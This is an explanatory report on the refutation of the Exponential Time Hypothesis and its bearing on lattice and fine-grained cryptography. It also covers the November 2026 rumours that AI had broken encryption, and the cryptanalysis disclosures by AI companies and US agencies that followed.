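The exact problems still have some bearing on security. The running time of the usual block-by-block attack on a lattice scheme depends mainly on how fast it can find short vectors in one block. An exponential lower bound for exact SVP would have been a reason to expect that this step can never become dramatically faster as blocks grow. The refutation removes that reason, which was already weak because the Euclidean bound needed an extra assumption and did not give a numerical constant. Without a constant, cryptographers could not have used the bound to choose a key size. They choose parameters from the running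 times of the best known algorithms, which the loss of a lower bound does not change.

Losing the bound also doesn't give anyone a new algorithm. To use a fast 3-SAT algorithm, an attacker needs to translate lattice problems into 3-SAT, and the reductions go the other way.

Exact algorithms for general lattices still take exponential time. For Euclidean CVP, a method from 2015 takes 2^(n+o(n)) steps. On 25 November, a month after the refutation, Aggarwal and Morolia published the first algorithm that solves exact CVP in time 2^(O(n)) for ℓ_p norms with p between 1 and 2. The best earlier method took about (log 2n)^(O(n)) steps, which is more than exponential. Their algorithm replaces the ℓ_p problem with Euclidean problems on randomly stretched copies of the lattice and solves those with existing methods. It advances a question that had been open since 2010 and does not draw on the new 3-SAT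 algorithms.

### Fine-grained cryptography and proofs of work

Cryptography normally requires that breaking a system take more than polynomial time. Fine-grained cryptography requires only a smaller gap between the users' work and the attacker's, such as a quadratic one. In a key-agreement scheme that Ralph Merkle proposed in the 1970s, if two users each do a billion steps, an eavesdropper needs about a billion billion. Such schemes interest theorists partly because they might be possible even if one-way functions don't exist.

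Some of this research relies on the Orthogonal Vectors problem. The input is two lists of n vectors of 0s and 1s, and the task is to pick one vector from each list so that the two never have a 1 in the same position. Comparing every pair takes about n^2 steps. Computational Complexity lists the problem among those whose hardness followed from the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis. If that hypothesis were true, no algorithm could solve the problem in n^(2−ε) steps for any fixed ε > 0 when the vectors have substantially more than log n entries.

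Ryan Williams's proof splits the N variables of a formula into two halves and lists all 2^(N/2) settings of each half. Each setting becomes a vector with one entry per rule, which is 1 if the setting does not satisfy that rule by itself. Two vectors, one from each half, have no 1 in the same position exactly when the combined setting satisfies every rule. Each list has length n = 2^(N/2), so an algorithm that found such a pair in n^1.9 steps would solve satisfiability in about 2^(0.95N) steps, faster than brute force.

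Marshall Ball, Alon Rosen, Manuel Sabin and Prashant Nalini Vasudevan used the presumed hardness of Orthogonal Vectors to design proofs of work, in which one party shows another that it has done a certain amount of computation. They also gave versions based on 3SUM and on finding shortest routes in a network. A proof of work needs challenges that are hard on average, so they expressed the number of orthogonal pairs as the value of a low-degree polynomial. The value of such a polynomial at any point can be calculated from its values at several random-looking points, so if it were easy to evaluate at random points, it would be easy to evaluate everywhere. Solving a challenge should take about n^2 steps, while checking the answer takes about n.

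The refutation removes one argument that Orthogonal Vectors is hard, but it does not supply a faster algorithm for the problem. A weaker form of the argument remains. Williams's translation works for rules of any length, and Brunner and colleagues note that the version of the strong hypothesis for such rules is still open. If that version is true, no algorithm solves Orthogonal Vectors in n^(2−ε) steps times a fixed power of the vectors' length.

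The security of a scheme in this area depends on the particular conjecture behind it. The conjectures about 3SUM and shortest paths never followed from either hypothesis, so the refutation does not affect them. They can still fail for other reasons. In November, Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Or Zamir refuted a related conjecture, about finding groups of k mutually linked points, by finding a faster algorithm.

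Bitcoin's proof of work uses none of these conjectures. Miners run inputs through SHA-256 until an input produces a hash below a target value.

### Subexponential and exponential security

Many theoretical constructions assume "subexponential security", which the refutation does not necessarily contradict, despite the name. The term usually means that, for some fixed ε above zero, no attacker who takes 2^(n^ε) steps has more than a tiny chance of success, where n is roughly the key length. Constructions of indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still works but hides how, commonly rely on such assumptions.

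The new algorithms are far too slow to conflict with assumptions that rule out attacks taking 2^(n^ε) steps. If n is a million and ε is one half, such an assumption rules out attacks that take 2^1,000 steps. Even if an attacker could write the search for the key as a 3-SAT formula with only a million variables, and the hidden constant in OpenAI's bound were 1, the bound would be about 2^967,000 steps. For any ε below 1, the bound exceeds 2^(n^ε) once n is large enough.

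Exponential security is a stronger assumption, under which every attack takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. The refutation could conflict with this assumption, but only if the attacker can express the search as a formula with short rules and a number of variables proportional to n. Researchers have to check this separately for each construction. The Exponential Time Hypothesis could not have justified either kind of assumption, because it is a worst-case conjecture.

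### The Satisfiability Hypothesis

Theorists began looking for a replacement for the hypothesis almost immediately. Aaronson (2026) reported the refutation on his blog. Brunner and colleagues cite a comment he left under that post on 27 October as one of the first sources for a weaker conjecture, Weak ETH. Michael Lampis proposed the same conjecture that day on a question-and-answer site for theoretical computer scientists, and Pasin Manurangsi used it, under the name "Almost-ETH", in a revised paper.

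Weak ETH is the hypothesis that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε > 0. The October algorithms do not refute it, because their exponent is smaller than n only by a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n.

Brunner and colleagues, who call themselves the MIT Hardness Group, then proved that Weak ETH is equivalent to Stearns and Hunt's 1990 Satisfiability Hypothesis, so a suitable replacement had been in the literature for 36 years. The 1990 hypothesis is the same claim, but for formulas with rules of any length and in terms of the length L of the whole formula instead of the number of variables.

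Proving the equivalence required moving between the two measures without losing too much. Going from long rules to short ones is easy, because a standard translation turns a formula of length L into a 3-SAT formula whose numbers of variables and rules are proportional to L. The difficulty is that a 3-SAT formula with n variables can have nearly n^3 rules, so L may be much larger than n.

Researchers used sparsification to split one formula with many rules into many formulas with fewer rules. For a small δ, it produces about 2^(n^(1−δ)) formulas, each with at most about n^(1+Cδ) rules, where C is a fixed constant. Suppose C is 4 and some algorithm solves formulas of length L in time 2^(L^0.9). With δ = 0.02, there are about 2^(n^0.98) new formulas, and each takes about 2^(n^0.972) steps. The total is below 2^(n^0.99) for large n, so the algorithm would refute Weak ETH. The older form of sparsification,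 used with the original hypothesis, creates 2^(ηn) formulas for a fixed η, which is too many for the total to stay below 2^(n^0.99).

This equivalence lets researchers keep their existing reductions and change only the conclusion. If a polynomial-time reduction turns a 3-SAT formula with s variables and rules into an instance of another problem with size about s^b, then under the Satisfiability Hypothesis no algorithm solves that problem in 2^(N^(1/b−ε)) steps on inputs of size N. The following two examples come from Brunner and colleagues' table and omit polynomial factors.

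| Problem on a network of n points | Ruled out under the Exponential Time Hypothesis | Ruled out under the Satisfiability Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 3-Coloring: colour the points with three colours so that linked points differ | 2^(o(n)) | 2^(n^(1−ε)) |
| Planar Hamiltonian Cycle: find a round trip through every point of a network drawn without crossing links | 2^(o(√n)) | 2^(n^(1/2−ε)) |

The loss is small. With ε = 0.01 and a million points, n^(1−ε) is about 871,000, compared with 1,000,000 for n, and n^(1/2−ε) is about 871, compared with 1,000 for √n.

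Their table contains no lattice problems, but the theorem behind it covers any reduction of this kind. The reduction from 3-SAT to exact Euclidean CVP produces a number of basis vectors proportional to the number of variables and clauses. The Satisfiability Hypothesis therefore rules out algorithms that solve this problem in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps. It cannot restore the sharper bound of 2^((1−ρ)n) for other norms, because that bound depended on the exact constant in the exponent. It also does not remove the √n barrier, so the repaired bound is no closer to applying to encryption than the original was.

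*Single-Exponential FPT Algorithms for Minimum Bisection and Matching Cut* (Kumabe, 2026) studies how quickly one can divide a network into two equal halves with at most k links between them. Kumabe took a different precaution by proving a lower bound that depends on how hard 3-SAT is assumed to be, so readers can substitute their own assumption. For example, if 3-SAT takes at least about 2^(s^0.99) steps on formulas with s variables and rules, the division problem takes at least about 2^((k/log k)^0.98). The bound will remain useful if someone finds a faster 3-SAT algorithm, unless that algorithm is so fast that the bound becomes trivial.

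### Logarithmic factors and the k × k Clique Hypothesis

Because ε can be any positive number, the Satisfiability Hypothesis is too coarse to separate running times whose exponents, such as n, n log n and n/log n, differ only by a logarithmic factor. This hardly matters for many problems, but some of the most precise results in the field were about exactly this factor.

The standard example is k × k Clique, a puzzle in which one picks a point from each row of a grid so that every two picked points are linked. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implied that no algorithm could do substantially better than trying all 2^(k log k) choices. The Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out only algorithms that take 2^(k^(1−ε)) steps, so one that takes 2^k steps may still exist. For k = 1,000, that would reduce the work from about 2^10,000 steps to 2^1,000. Such an algorithm would solve 3-SAT in roughly 2^(s/log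 s) steps, which is faster than the October algorithms but still consistent with the Satisfiability Hypothesis.

On 30 October, Stefan Szeider proposed assuming the lost bound directly. His k × k Clique Hypothesis is that no algorithm solves the puzzle in 2^(o(k log k)) steps. According to Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, the hypothesis restores several of the old bounds in full, including one for Line Distortion, the problem of placing the points of a network on a line without stretching distances too much. It also implies that finding k mutually linked points among n takes n to a power proportional to k, even allowing for any additional factor that depends only on k.

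This hypothesis has much less support than the Exponential Time Hypothesis had. It is new, and the main reason to believe it now is that the obvious ways of applying the October algorithms to the puzzle fail. Molter instead started from the older assumption FPT ≠ W[1], which the k × k Clique Hypothesis implies. For Line Distortion and several other problems, this weaker assumption gives almost the original bound, but it rules out only algorithms for which one can compute how large the input must be before a given saving appears.

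### The WIRED headline

On 29 October, *WIRED* published an article by Isabella Ward headlined "An AI breakthrough has made decades of computer science research 'irrelevant'". Brunner and colleagues replied that the robustness of the old lower bounds "stands in stark contrast" to it. They have a good case for the reductions, which took most of the effort and which researchers can reuse with the new premise.

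The reply does depend on an unproved conjecture, which a further improvement in 3-SAT algorithms could refute too.

Some of the old bounds also cannot be repaired. The claim that 3-Coloring has no 2^(o(n)) algorithm is now known to be false, because two true/false variables can record each point's colour and the new algorithms can solve the resulting formula. *Subexponential-Time Exact-One Hitting Set* gives a less obvious example. The problem is to choose some of r elements so that every set in a given list contains exactly one chosen element. Richard Karp included it among the 21 problems he proved NP-complete in 1972. The sets can be large, so translating the problem directly into a formula requires long rules or many extra variables.

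The paper avoids this by constructing two 3-SAT formulas, each with at most 2r variables, and subtracting one formula's solution count from the other's. Every invalid choice adds the same amount to both counts, so it cancels out. For the elements 1, 2 and 3 and the sets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the formulas have six and four solutions, so there are two valid choices, {2} and {1, 3}. The method works only because OpenAI's algorithm counts solutions, and it gives a subexponential algorithm for a problem that appeared to need long rules.

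## The November rumours that encryption had been broken

By the last weekend of November 2026, many people had heard that an AI company had broken RSA, and some had heard that one had proved P = NP. No company had announced either. The claims grew out of real advances in mathematics, a discovery about lattices, and a series of unsourced posts.

### How the rumours began

People were predicting that AI would break encryption long before the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In March, the programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot, published *Polynomial Time Factoring Algorithm* (2026). He saw "no reason factoring should be hard" and expected AI to find a fast method by studying the problem's structure further. He contrasted factoring with satisfiability, which he said might have no structure to exploit. So far the opposite has happened in published work, where AI has found a new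 algorithm for satisfiability but no faster one for factoring. In September, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, published *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026), which started from AI results on the Jacobian conjecture and the Navier–Stokes equations, although encryption doesn't depend on either problem.

America 2.0 traces the claim that AI companies might be hiding a break of RSA to October, the month of Drake's warning about elliptic curves. Alex Thorn, head of research at the cryptocurrency firm Galaxy Digital, reconstructed the timeline of the posts that followed. They named no sources and covered elliptic-curve signatures on 15 November, lattices on 20 November, factoring on 21 November and P = NP on 24 November.

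Other accounts fit this order. According to Recht, Anthropic employees presented unpublished results to cryptographers and people from the cryptocurrency business at MIT on 16 November, and the paper Anthropic later released was about lattices. The lattice posts came four days after the talk, so they may have been a leak. The elliptic curve posts came a day before the talk, so they can't have been based on it, though someone could have told the posters about an earlier briefing.

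The P = NP posts came the day after Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP. This result concerns an algebraic version of P versus NP and, if anything, suggests that P and NP differ. A reader who saw only that AI had settled a related problem might have wrongly concluded that P = NP, but there is no direct evidence that the rumour started this way.

There is also no evidence that any of these posts cited the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. None of the four subjects is 3-SAT, and America 2.0 mentions the refutation only as one of the companies' published results, adding that it does not concern factoring. The refutation may have made the rumours easier to believe, because AI had just found an algorithm that most specialists thought impossible, but it would not have been a good argument for them.

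The factoring rumour may also have come from six AI-generated mathematics papers from Google Research, according to BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026). Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the wallet maker Ledger, explained that these papers only prove the running time of the number field sieve, the best published factoring method, without the unproved assumptions that earlier analyses had needed. A better proof does not make the sieve faster, and the recommended RSA key lengths already allow for its speed. The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) reported that Guillemet also doubted that anyone had completely broken a cryptosystem. He had better evidence for his account of the Google papers, which anyone could read, than for his doubts about what OpenAI and Anthropic had not published.

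### What Aaronson wrote

The rumours reached a much larger audience through Scott Aaronson, who knows many people in the field and once worked for OpenAI. His posts were more careful than most reports about them.

On 24 November, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) discussed the proofs that VP ≠ VNP. He had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and the new proofs raised it to 96%. A small reduction made sense, since the refutation removed one of the ways P and NP could have differed, but he still thought P = NP very unlikely.

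BigGo Finance reported that Aaronson had said OpenAI or Anthropic might have found a polynomial-time factoring method for ordinary computers. The claim seems to come from a comment he left under the post at 10:48 that evening, since neither that post nor the next one contains it.

The next day, Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, predicted that AI would produce many surprising algorithms and that some of them "will break currently deployed cryptosystems". He added that he was "virtually certain, from multiple reliable sources" that the companies already had "one or more bombshells in that area". He was much less sure what they were, because he had not seen any details or heard directly from anyone at the companies, and he worried that the story had become garbled in retelling. He told readers worried about their Bitcoin wallets that he had nothing to tell them about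 whether ECDSA was broken.

Readers could easily combine the prediction and the report and conclude that a company already had an algorithm that broke a deployed system. Zvi thought much of the early talk came from this kind of misreading. In the same post, Aaronson wrote that he now felt a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far", which contradicted the P = NP rumour.

On 27 November, in *Every call*, Aaronson (2026) answered questions in an imaginary phone call from a financial newsletter. By then he had "specific information" that the companies would soon release a major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis, which he said would not put any deployed cryptosystem in imminent danger. He had also heard many rumours of more dangerous breaks. He had nothing specific on those but took them seriously, partly because earlier rumours about the companies' mathematics had proved correct. He also thought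 it would be "astonishing" luck if every current system survived the new AI mathematicians unscathed.

EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026) appeared less than three hours later. Its headline went further than the post, which had left open whether the rumours of dangerous breaks were true. Within three days, the press had said both that Aaronson had reported a factoring breakthrough and that he had denied one.

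The discovery became public on 30 November. Charles Hoskinson, the founder of the cryptocurrency Cardano, had been among those briefed on it. He had posted a hash of the paper's title, which would let him prove later that he had known it. Michael DeBono then used two AI models to guess likely titles until one title produced the same hash. This required no weakness in the hash function, because a hash hides only text that nobody can guess.

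The title described quantum algorithms for certain structured lattices. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) called the result a huge development in cryptanalysis but saw no imminent danger, because the attack needs a quantum computer, its hidden constants are enormous, and systems that use these lattices apparently combine them with other cryptography. He warned that later work often improves such constants. He still had only rumours of worse discoveries, and he could not trace their origin.

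### The last weekend of November

Recht blamed Aaronson's post of 25 November for starting a "whisper campaign". On Friday the 27th, someone posted on X that an AI company had reportedly cracked 2,048-bit RSA. On Saturday, *The Guardian* ran a headline about "bombshell" revelations that could cause global chaos, and on Sunday, Elon Musk endorsed the RSA rumour.

Aaronson's post clearly helped the story spread but did not start it. Thorn dates the first factoring posts to 21 November, and The Defiant was already covering the factoring rumour three hours after Aaronson's post appeared. America 2.0 noted that *The Guardian*'s article said no AI company had made a concrete announcement about encryption. *Nature* had reported on 26 November that it could not confirm the rumours.

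Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rumors of AI Cryptography Breakthrough Spark Frenzy* (2026) summarised an explainer in *MIT Technology Review*, which said it was too early to judge the threat. The explainer described several AI achievements that gave the rumours some credibility, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and two that directly concerned RSA.

In September, an Anthropic engineer had used Claude to help factor a 270-digit number. Claude coordinated the computing capacity but did not find a new algorithm. The number had about 897 bits, compared with 829 bits for the number that researchers factored in 2020. Factoring a 2,048-bit key would still take more than 30 billion times as much work, by the usual formula for the number field sieve. The factorisation is evidence that AI can organise a large computation, but it does not make keys of the usual length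 less safe.

In November, Google DeepMind reported that AI agents working under human supervision had found two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA systems. Attackers can sometimes break RSA systems without factoring a well-made key. America 2.0 gives two older examples. In 2012, researchers recovered the private keys of tens of thousands of network devices that had generated them with too little randomness. In 2017, others found a flaw in Infineon security chips that made some 1,024-bit and 2,048-bit keys practical to factor. An AI system that found more flaws like these could break many real keys without any advance in factoring, so "AI has broken RSA" could be true of some products even if the mathematics behind them remained unbroken.

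Some people acted on the rumour while treating it as unconfirmed. On 29 November, the programmer Christine Lemmer-Webber (2026) advised people to check their infrastructure and replace RSA keys with elliptic-curve ones. She argued that this was a good idea anyway, and that those who waited for an announcement would have to rush. Looking for old keys is reasonable, but the choice of replacement depended on which rumour was true. Someone who believed the posts of 15 November would have moved away from elliptic curves, while someone who believed the posts of 20 November would have hesitated to adopt lattices. If P equalled NP in a practical sense, none of these replacements would have helped.

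By the next day, attention had begun to shift from RSA to lattices. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) quoted a cryptographer who called Anthropic's forthcoming paper "very significant" but no threat to RSA.

### Recht's criticism

On 1 December, the day after Anthropic released the paper, Recht called the result "a total nothing" and accused Anthropic of running a scare campaign. He argued that the algorithm would need a quantum computer larger than the universe, and that useful quantum computers do not exist. Shor's algorithm, a far more efficient quantum attack on RSA, had been known for 32 years without causing a catastrophe. Recht saw no reason for Anthropic to keep such a result secret after presenting it at MIT, and thought the secrecy had let the rumours spread unchecked.

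Aaronson agreed with that last point. Since there was no imminent threat, he did not understand why Anthropic had not released the paper once the rumours began. He defended his own part by saying that readers had asked him directly and he had refused to lie. But an honest answer can still mislead people if it leaves them to fill in the details. For two days, his readers had to guess whether "bombshells" in cryptanalysis meant a theorem, a way to steal from bank accounts, or something in between.

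Neither man thought the lattice result endangered anyone's current encryption. They disagreed about whether it mattered, mainly because they have different expectations for quantum computing. Recht doubts that anyone will ever build a useful quantum computer, in which case a quantum attack is harmless however much its constants improve. Aaronson takes the prospect seriously. An unexpected quantum algorithm matters to people choosing post-quantum systems now, even if nobody can run it.

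Recht's case against the RSA rumour was strong on the evidence available on 1 December. His wider suggestion that nothing was behind the alarm stopped being credible a day or so later, when US agencies issued warnings. According to Zvi, those warnings were based on other, unpublished findings at both companies.

### Cryptocurrency prices

The price ticker on CoinLab's *Aaronson says AI labs likely hold cryptography breakthroughs* (2026) showed bitcoin at $60,752 and ether at $1,666 on 29 November, both slightly up. The site's market mood index was at 11 out of 100, indicating extreme fear, but the index does not show what traders were afraid of.

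A fall in cryptocurrency prices during November would not by itself show that the rumours had caused it. The rumours emerged over two weeks, so there was no single moment when investors learned of them, and prices also respond to interest rates, regulation and investors' appetite for risk. Separating these causes would require comparing price movements within minutes or hours of particular posts with those of similar assets that a break in encryption would not affect.

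The price level is a little more informative. If most traders had believed that someone could already compute private keys, they would hardly have paid $60,000 for a bitcoin. But traders had no access to the companies' unpublished work either, so their confidence is weak evidence of what that work contained.

### Which rumours came true

The table compares Thorn's chronology with the public record on 5 December.

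| First posts | Subject | Public record by 5 December |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November | Elliptic-curve signatures | No published break |
| 20 November | Lattices | Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that is too slow to run |
| 21 November | Factoring and RSA | No published break |
| 24 November | P = NP | No published proof; the problem is still open |

One of the four rumours was partly right, which is not impressive. Together they covered all the main kinds of public-key cryptography, so a discovery about any kind would have seemed to confirm one of them. The lattice rumour deserves more credit if it was a leak from the MIT talk, but a reader on 20 November had no way to tell it apart from the others.

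The more general claim, that the companies had important unpublished results in cryptanalysis, was correct. Anthropic's lattice paper confirmed it, and so did the US agencies, which disclosed that AI companies had reported findings affecting "some cryptography currently in use". *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?* (Stone, 2026) reports that the agencies did not name an algorithm and saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The rumours about RSA and elliptic curves are therefore unconfirmed. The official statements leave open the possibility that one of them was partly true, but contradict the version in which RSA had collapsed and chaos was about to follow.

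Aaronson was more accurate than the rumours he repeated, because he said he was confident that something existed but unsure what it was. Even so, "multiple reliable sources" may have been weaker support than it sounds. If several of his informants had heard about the same talk or briefing, their agreement would have confirmed that it took place, but would not have been independent evidence of what the discovery could do.

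## What the laboratories and the US government disclosed

Between July and December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and several US agencies made disclosures about AI and cryptography. These are better evidence than the November rumours because they come from named organisations. They concern cryptosystems directly, whereas the October theorem gives a running time for 3-SAT and does not cover any named cryptosystem. Anyone can check the theorem's proof, but outsiders cannot check the most serious findings in the disclosures, because the companies reported them privately and have not published them.

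### HAWK and reduced-round AES

On 28 July, Anthropic published two attacks found by its model Claude Mythos. One recovers keys in HAWK, a proposed lattice-based signature scheme, and roughly halves its security level. HAWK's designers had released a weakened version as a challenge, and Anthropic's code, which anyone can run to check the result, broke it in a few hours.

Doubling the key size could restore the lost security, but it would reduce HAWK's efficiency, which was its main attraction. The cryptographer Matthew Green thought HAWK was now very unlikely to become a standard. The attack does not apply to FN-DSA, a related scheme that NIST is standardising, because FN-DSA relies on a different problem.

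The other attack is on a shortened version of AES. The full cipher scrambles a message in 10, 12 or 14 rounds, depending on key length, and the attack works on seven. It takes about 2^89 operations, and the attacker must first get the key's owner to encrypt about 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice. At a billion messages a second, encrypting them would take more than a million billion years. Cryptographers already knew several attacks on seven rounds, and this one is a modest improvement on a method from 2013. According to Basis Desk's *Anthropic AI Cryptanalysis Does Not Break Bitcoin or RSA* (2026), an AI-written news item, Anthropic said at the time that neither attack had any practical effect on systems in use.

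Green considered the HAWK attack important and the AES attack a small step. The HAWK attack concerned him because Claude had applied well-known tools more thoroughly than people had, without needing new mathematics, and he thought the same approach might work elsewhere. Public-key cryptography depends on a handful of problems, and Green thought too few people had studied them, even older ones such as RSA, for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. He was less worried about symmetric ciphers.

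Green also warned that models produce many results that look right but are wrong. Recovering a key with an attack proves that the attack works, but nobody can run the 2^89 operations needed to check whether the AES attack is as fast as predicted.

### Google's papers on factoring

On 25 November, Google Research posted six mathematics papers totalling 274 pages, without a press release. 杨 (2026), in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论*, reports that a system of AI agents called Cogentic wrote them from the problem statements alone, with no human mathematician involved. The first rumours about factoring had appeared four days earlier, so the papers may have added to them but can't have started them.

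Two of the papers are about factoring. One gives a randomised algorithm whose proved running time has the same general form as the number field sieve's, improving on a bound that had stood since 1992. The other gives the first deterministic factoring algorithm that provably runs in subexponential time.

Neither helps an attacker. The constant in the exponent of the randomised algorithm's running time is 105, compared with about 1.92 for the sieve. Replacing 1.92 with 105 in the sieve's formula gives a bound of about 2^6,400 steps for a 2,048-bit key, far more than it would take to try every possible smaller factor.

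A third paper improves the proved bounds for discrete logarithms in certain number systems that cryptographers stopped using after 2014. It does not apply to elliptic curves. The papers therefore leave every deployed system as secure as before.

### Anthropic's lattice result

On 16 November, Anthropic showed a group of cryptographers a collection of lattice results, which it published on 30 November, the day their main title became public. The most prominent is a quantum algorithm for problems on module lattices, the structured lattices used in NIST's ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards. The size of such a lattice depends on its degree n, the size of each block, and its rank k, roughly the number of blocks. For a fixed rank, the algorithm takes n^(O(log n)) steps, which is quasi-polynomial.

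CIRG, the group that assessed the result, consists of 21 cryptographers who came together to advise on the responsible disclosure of code-breaking discoveries, according to Basis Desk. Anthropic had briefed several of them in advance. The group estimated how many quantum operations it would take to attack the smallest versions of the two standards, with AI models helping to optimise the attack, and found that even 2^1,000 would be far too few. The best earlier attacks need far fewer operations and are already out of reach.

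The algorithm does so badly on the standards partly because ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding blocks. ML-KEM-512, for example, has rank k = 2 and ML-KEM-1024 has rank k = 4. The algorithm's running time grows slowly with n but exponentially with a power of k, so it has an advantage only when the blocks are much larger than those in the standards.

With n = 256 and logarithms to base 2, n^(log n) alone is only 256^8, or 2^64. The constants and the dependence on rank raise the total to far above 2^1,000, but later researchers might reduce both. CIRG expected improvements in the near future but did not know whether they would make the standards any easier to break.

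Anthropic reported no faster attack on mainstream lattice systems for ordinary computers, and no faster quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Some of its other results strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. CIRG treated this failure to find attacks as meaningful evidence of security and asked AI companies to publish more such failures, including which systems they had tried to break and how much effort they had spent. The result does not cover RSA or elliptic curves. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had read the paper before its release, said that it did not break RSA, Bitcoin or Ethereum.

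Ryan, writing for the security company Trail of Bits, advised people who already use the lattice standards to do nothing for now. Someone who rushes to replace keys may make a mistake that exposes data, and that risk is greater than the risk from the new algorithm. Many people use ML-KEM without knowing it, since Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage all support it. Ryan still thought cryptographers should reassess how strong the standards' keys are, and expected this to take weeks or months.

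For the longer term, CIRG advised combining schemes that rely on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break them all, and building systems in which one scheme can quickly replace another. It also urged NIST to standardise a wider range of schemes, even less efficient ones. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a Reuters report that Anthropic had lowered its "long-term confidence" in two major post-quantum standards. Once Anthropic released the papers, any specialist could examine them.

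### The government's warnings

The warnings of 2 December concerned separate discoveries, which American AI companies had reported privately. In a joint statement about these discoveries, the NSA (the US National Security Agency), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's cyber office said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". That does not rule out a narrower threat, such as an expensive attack on a few valuable targets. The agencies consulted the companies in making their assessment, so it does not independently confirm what the companies later said.

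On the same day, the NSA told the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems, which handle classified and military information, to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Paoletto reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the agency described the discoveries as a threat in addition to quantum computing, but did not specify what they were or which systems they affected. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician at Florida Atlantic University who has worked on cryptography, told her that such a warning was "quite rare".

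The NSA's accompanying guidance was more concrete and, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, told operators to find and remove several encryption methods that the government has not approved, including some that websites commonly use. This does not show that anyone has broken those methods, because the operators' systems have to follow the NSA's list of approved algorithms, CNSA 2.0, in any case. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, noted that a CNSA 2.0 deadline was due on 1 January.

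Some of the NSA's reasons for haste would have applied without any new discovery. In *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Hale (2026) reported the agency's argument that delay exposes sensitive information, raises costs and disrupts critical missions. An eavesdropper can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once a better attack exists, so information that must stay secret for decades needs protection before then.

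The same day, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the government's advice in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*. They urged organisations to adopt NIST's standards as soon as possible but gave no information about the discoveries.

A day later, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It also told organisations to accelerate their transition, starting with their most critical systems. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, pointed out that NIST named no algorithms and seemed to be discussing only the published lattice work, which left the private disclosures unaddressed.

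NIST promised an earlier date for retiring older public-key cryptography. Its existing timetable was only five weeks old. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) had reported it on 27 October. Under it, federal agencies were to adopt post-quantum methods for agreeing on keys by 2030 and for signatures by 2031, and NIST would stop allowing the older methods after 2035.

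### The joint statement of 5 December

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI then issued their own statement, saying that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models in recent months. The companies confirmed that these discoveries were behind the government's announcement. They said the weaknesses were mathematical and had always existed, which distinguishes them from programming errors that a software update could fix.

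The companies did not name the affected systems, but they recommended moving to NIST's post-quantum standards, saying that the mathematics behind them does not share the weaknesses. Those standards replace public-key encryption and signatures, so the affected systems are probably of that kind, such as RSA or elliptic curves. Switching to ML-KEM would not help if AES were broken. One of NIST's post-quantum signature schemes is built entirely from hash functions, and some versions of it use SHA-256, so a serious break of SHA-256 would be hard to reconcile with the claim that the standards are unaffected.

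The companies said the findings are not an immediate threat to the public, but they moved the deadline for migrating their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with an earlier deadline for critical systems. The new deadline is better evidence of their concern than the wording of their statement, because changing a large company's cryptography is expensive. A deadline several months away also suggests that they do not expect attacks within days, though it may be the fastest they can manage.

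Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, which makes it more likely that others will find them too. Both companies cited similar research by laboratories outside the United States as a reason for urgency. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and have restricted access to the findings. They are also adding safeguards so that their models do not help people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

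Several people tried to fill the gaps. Soghoian collected their views:

- Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, said that the company had been briefed and that the matter was serious. He advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected.
- Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that there might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that works on ordinary computers.
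- Bruce Schneier, a security expert, had heard from a source he considered reliable that someone had broken P-256, a curve used across much of the internet. He added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people.
- Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories, which he saw as a strategic priority and not an emergency.

Cryptographers often call a scheme broken once an attack needs less computation than the scheme was designed to withstand, even if the attack is still impractical to run. Schneier's report could therefore be true even if nobody can forge a signature. Bitcoin and Ethereum wallets use a different 256-bit curve from P-256. A general method for elliptic curves would affect both, but one that exploited a peculiarity of P-256 might not affect wallets. Neither company has confirmed that elliptic curves are involved. On 3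 December, before the companies' statement, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to move quickly.

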